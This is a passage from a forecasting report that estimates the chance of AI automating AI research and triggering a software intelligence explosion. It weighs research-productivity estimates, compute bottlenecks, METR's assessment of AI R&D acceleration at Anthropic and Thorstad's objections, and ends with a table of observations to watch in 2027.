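These figures don't rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how they compare with the size of the gains. Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about 4 times, so β for chips is about 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by 5% a year while efficiency rose by between 1% and 2%, so β is about 3. Progress would keep accelerating at the chip value and fade at the economy-wide value. AI software is like chips in that a single industry is working toward measurable targets. But chip makers also benefited from better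 materials, instruments and software developed elsewhere, which makes their own research look more productive than it was.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, for the value of r in AI software itself. Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles, or 1/β in this report's equation. If every value in the range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there is a 58% chance that r is above 1. They estimated a chance of about 60% that automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

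### Scarce compute

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software does not add chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of experiments, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 41%. Progress then accelerates only if β is below 0.5 instead of 1. In Davidson and Houlden's terms, this halves r. A forecaster who thinks their range for r allows too little for compute could halve the whole range, which would lower the chance that r exceeds 1 from 58% to 27%.

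The square-root formula may still overestimate the speed-up, because it lets enough labour make up for any shortage of experiments. If experiments take up a third of a project's time and nobody can shorten them, progress can never run more than three times as fast, as with the chip factory in Yudkowsky's example. But better algorithms let some experiments use less compute, which has the same effect as having more chips. How much that helps depends on how often an idea that works in a small model also works in a large one.

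METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

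Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. Nostalgebraist's alternative, that Anthropic is only now getting the speed-up OpenAI had in 2024, remains possible.

Cotra works out what it would take for AI progress to double in speed. Some of that progress comes from more computing power, which grew no faster than before. If software contributed between half and two thirds of past progress, it would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. She rounds this to 2 to 3 times and applies the square-root formula, under which labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive. Ideas also run out faster when people find them faster, so she guesses that the requirement is now about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

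The figure of 10 is hard to reconcile with Epoch's results. Under the weak-links formula used for economic output, a tenfold gain means AI is doing 68% of the work. AI might do that much at Anthropic, because its unreleased models are better than the public ones and much of its research is programming. Alternatively, the doubling might be smaller or have other causes. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is consistent with either possibility.

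### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for runaway self-improvement is much too weak for so large a claim. He draws partly on Bloom and colleagues to argue that if ideas get harder to find, it becomes increasingly difficult to keep the growth rate rising for as long as the hypothesis requires. He adds that any part of the process that AI cannot speed up becomes a bottleneck, that growth runs into physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

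The calculation for chips answers the first point. Falling research productivity slows a feedback loop but stops it only if β is above 1, or above 0.5 when experiments are scarce. Thorstad's chess evidence depends on the unit of measurement. Every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much research a better model would do.

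His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Laboratories would need AI to take over nearly every step of the work, including judgment about which experiments to run, where it does worst on tests. His doubts are also strongest for a long explosion. Making three years of progress in one year takes only a few doublings of pace, and Anthropic may have made the first. Improvement by a factor of thousands would require the pace to keep doubling many more times on much the same chips. So his argument should lower the chance of ten years of progress in one year much more than the chance of three.

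### Working through the steps

Most of the data remain usable for the first question, since test scores, staff tests and forecasters' records all describe the world before the event. For the second question, past rates of progress are only a lower bound, and only while AI adds to research effort. That bound would no longer hold if laboratories chose to slow down. Pachocki has proposed that they agree on limits, partly based on loss, and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Estimates of β remain usable with a wider range, because AI systems doing research might run out of ideas at a different rate from people. Past construction times for chip factories remain usable until AI can speed up construction too.

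The reference classes for the first question give widely different probabilities. If the time-horizon trend continues, AI could do a year's research work on real tasks between 2030 and 2033, which might justify a 40% chance by the end of 2029. The tournament panel's dates for all professions might justify 10%, after some adjustment for its forecasters' earlier caution. Davidson's 2021 priors give even less, but they don't account for AI progress since then. For the second question, the rival classes are chips, with a β of 0.2, and the whole economy, with a β of 3.

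Trend breaks are more frequent in these AI series than in economic ones. METR's time horizons, the capability scores of OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's loss are each only a few years old, and each has had one break. At one break every five years, the chance that a given series changes pace again within three years is about 45%. But these breaks happened while humans were doing the research, and most changed the pace about twofold. They are a reason to widen the range around the trend, but they don't show how often a technology starts to improve itself.

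Averaging 40% and 10% gives a 25% chance that AI does nearly all AI research by the end of 2029. If it does, the chance of three years' progress in one by the end of 2030 might be 40%, which is between the 58% and 27% from the two versions of r. If it does not, the chance is perhaps 10%, since one company may already be moving at twice its old pace. The combined forecast is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 17.5%. More than 40% of that comes from the case where people still do a large share of the research, whereas nearly all of the explosive growth forecast came from the case where the break happens.

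### Observations for 2027

The table lists four things a forecaster could look for by the end of 2027. The second and third columns are guesses at how likely each would be if AI will do nearly all AI research by the end of 2029, and if it won't. The last two columns show what the 25% would change to.

| Observation | If it is coming | If not | Forecast if seen | Forecast if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
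| An outside evaluator puts a laboratory at three times its 2024–25 pace | 50% | 10% | 63% | 16% |
| A model meets Epoch's staff standard at planning research | 70% | 20% | 54% | 11% |
| The time horizon passes 200 hours on METR's tasks | 60% | 25% | 44% | 15% |
| OpenAI's loss keeps falling by more than 0.1 a year | 60% | 40% | 33% | 18% |

The horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 270 by November 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, but only to about 90 if it doubled every seven months. Whether it passes 200 hours by then would therefore help distinguish the two trends. METR will need far more tasks with measured human times before an estimate that long is very meaningful.

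Loss has the weakest effect because it could keep falling while other stages of training stall. Lorica notes that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, so in 2027 loss might fall more slowly while capability grew as fast as before. If loss flattens without such a limit, gw's account of a one-time catch-up becomes more likely.

A second visit by METR to Anthropic would help answer both questions. The pace should have risen well above two times if AI is speeding up its own development, but should still be near two if Anthropic only had a late version of OpenAI's 2024 speed-up. The observations overlap because a better model would improve several at once, so a forecaster who sees three of them should update slightly more than the strongest one alone would justify.
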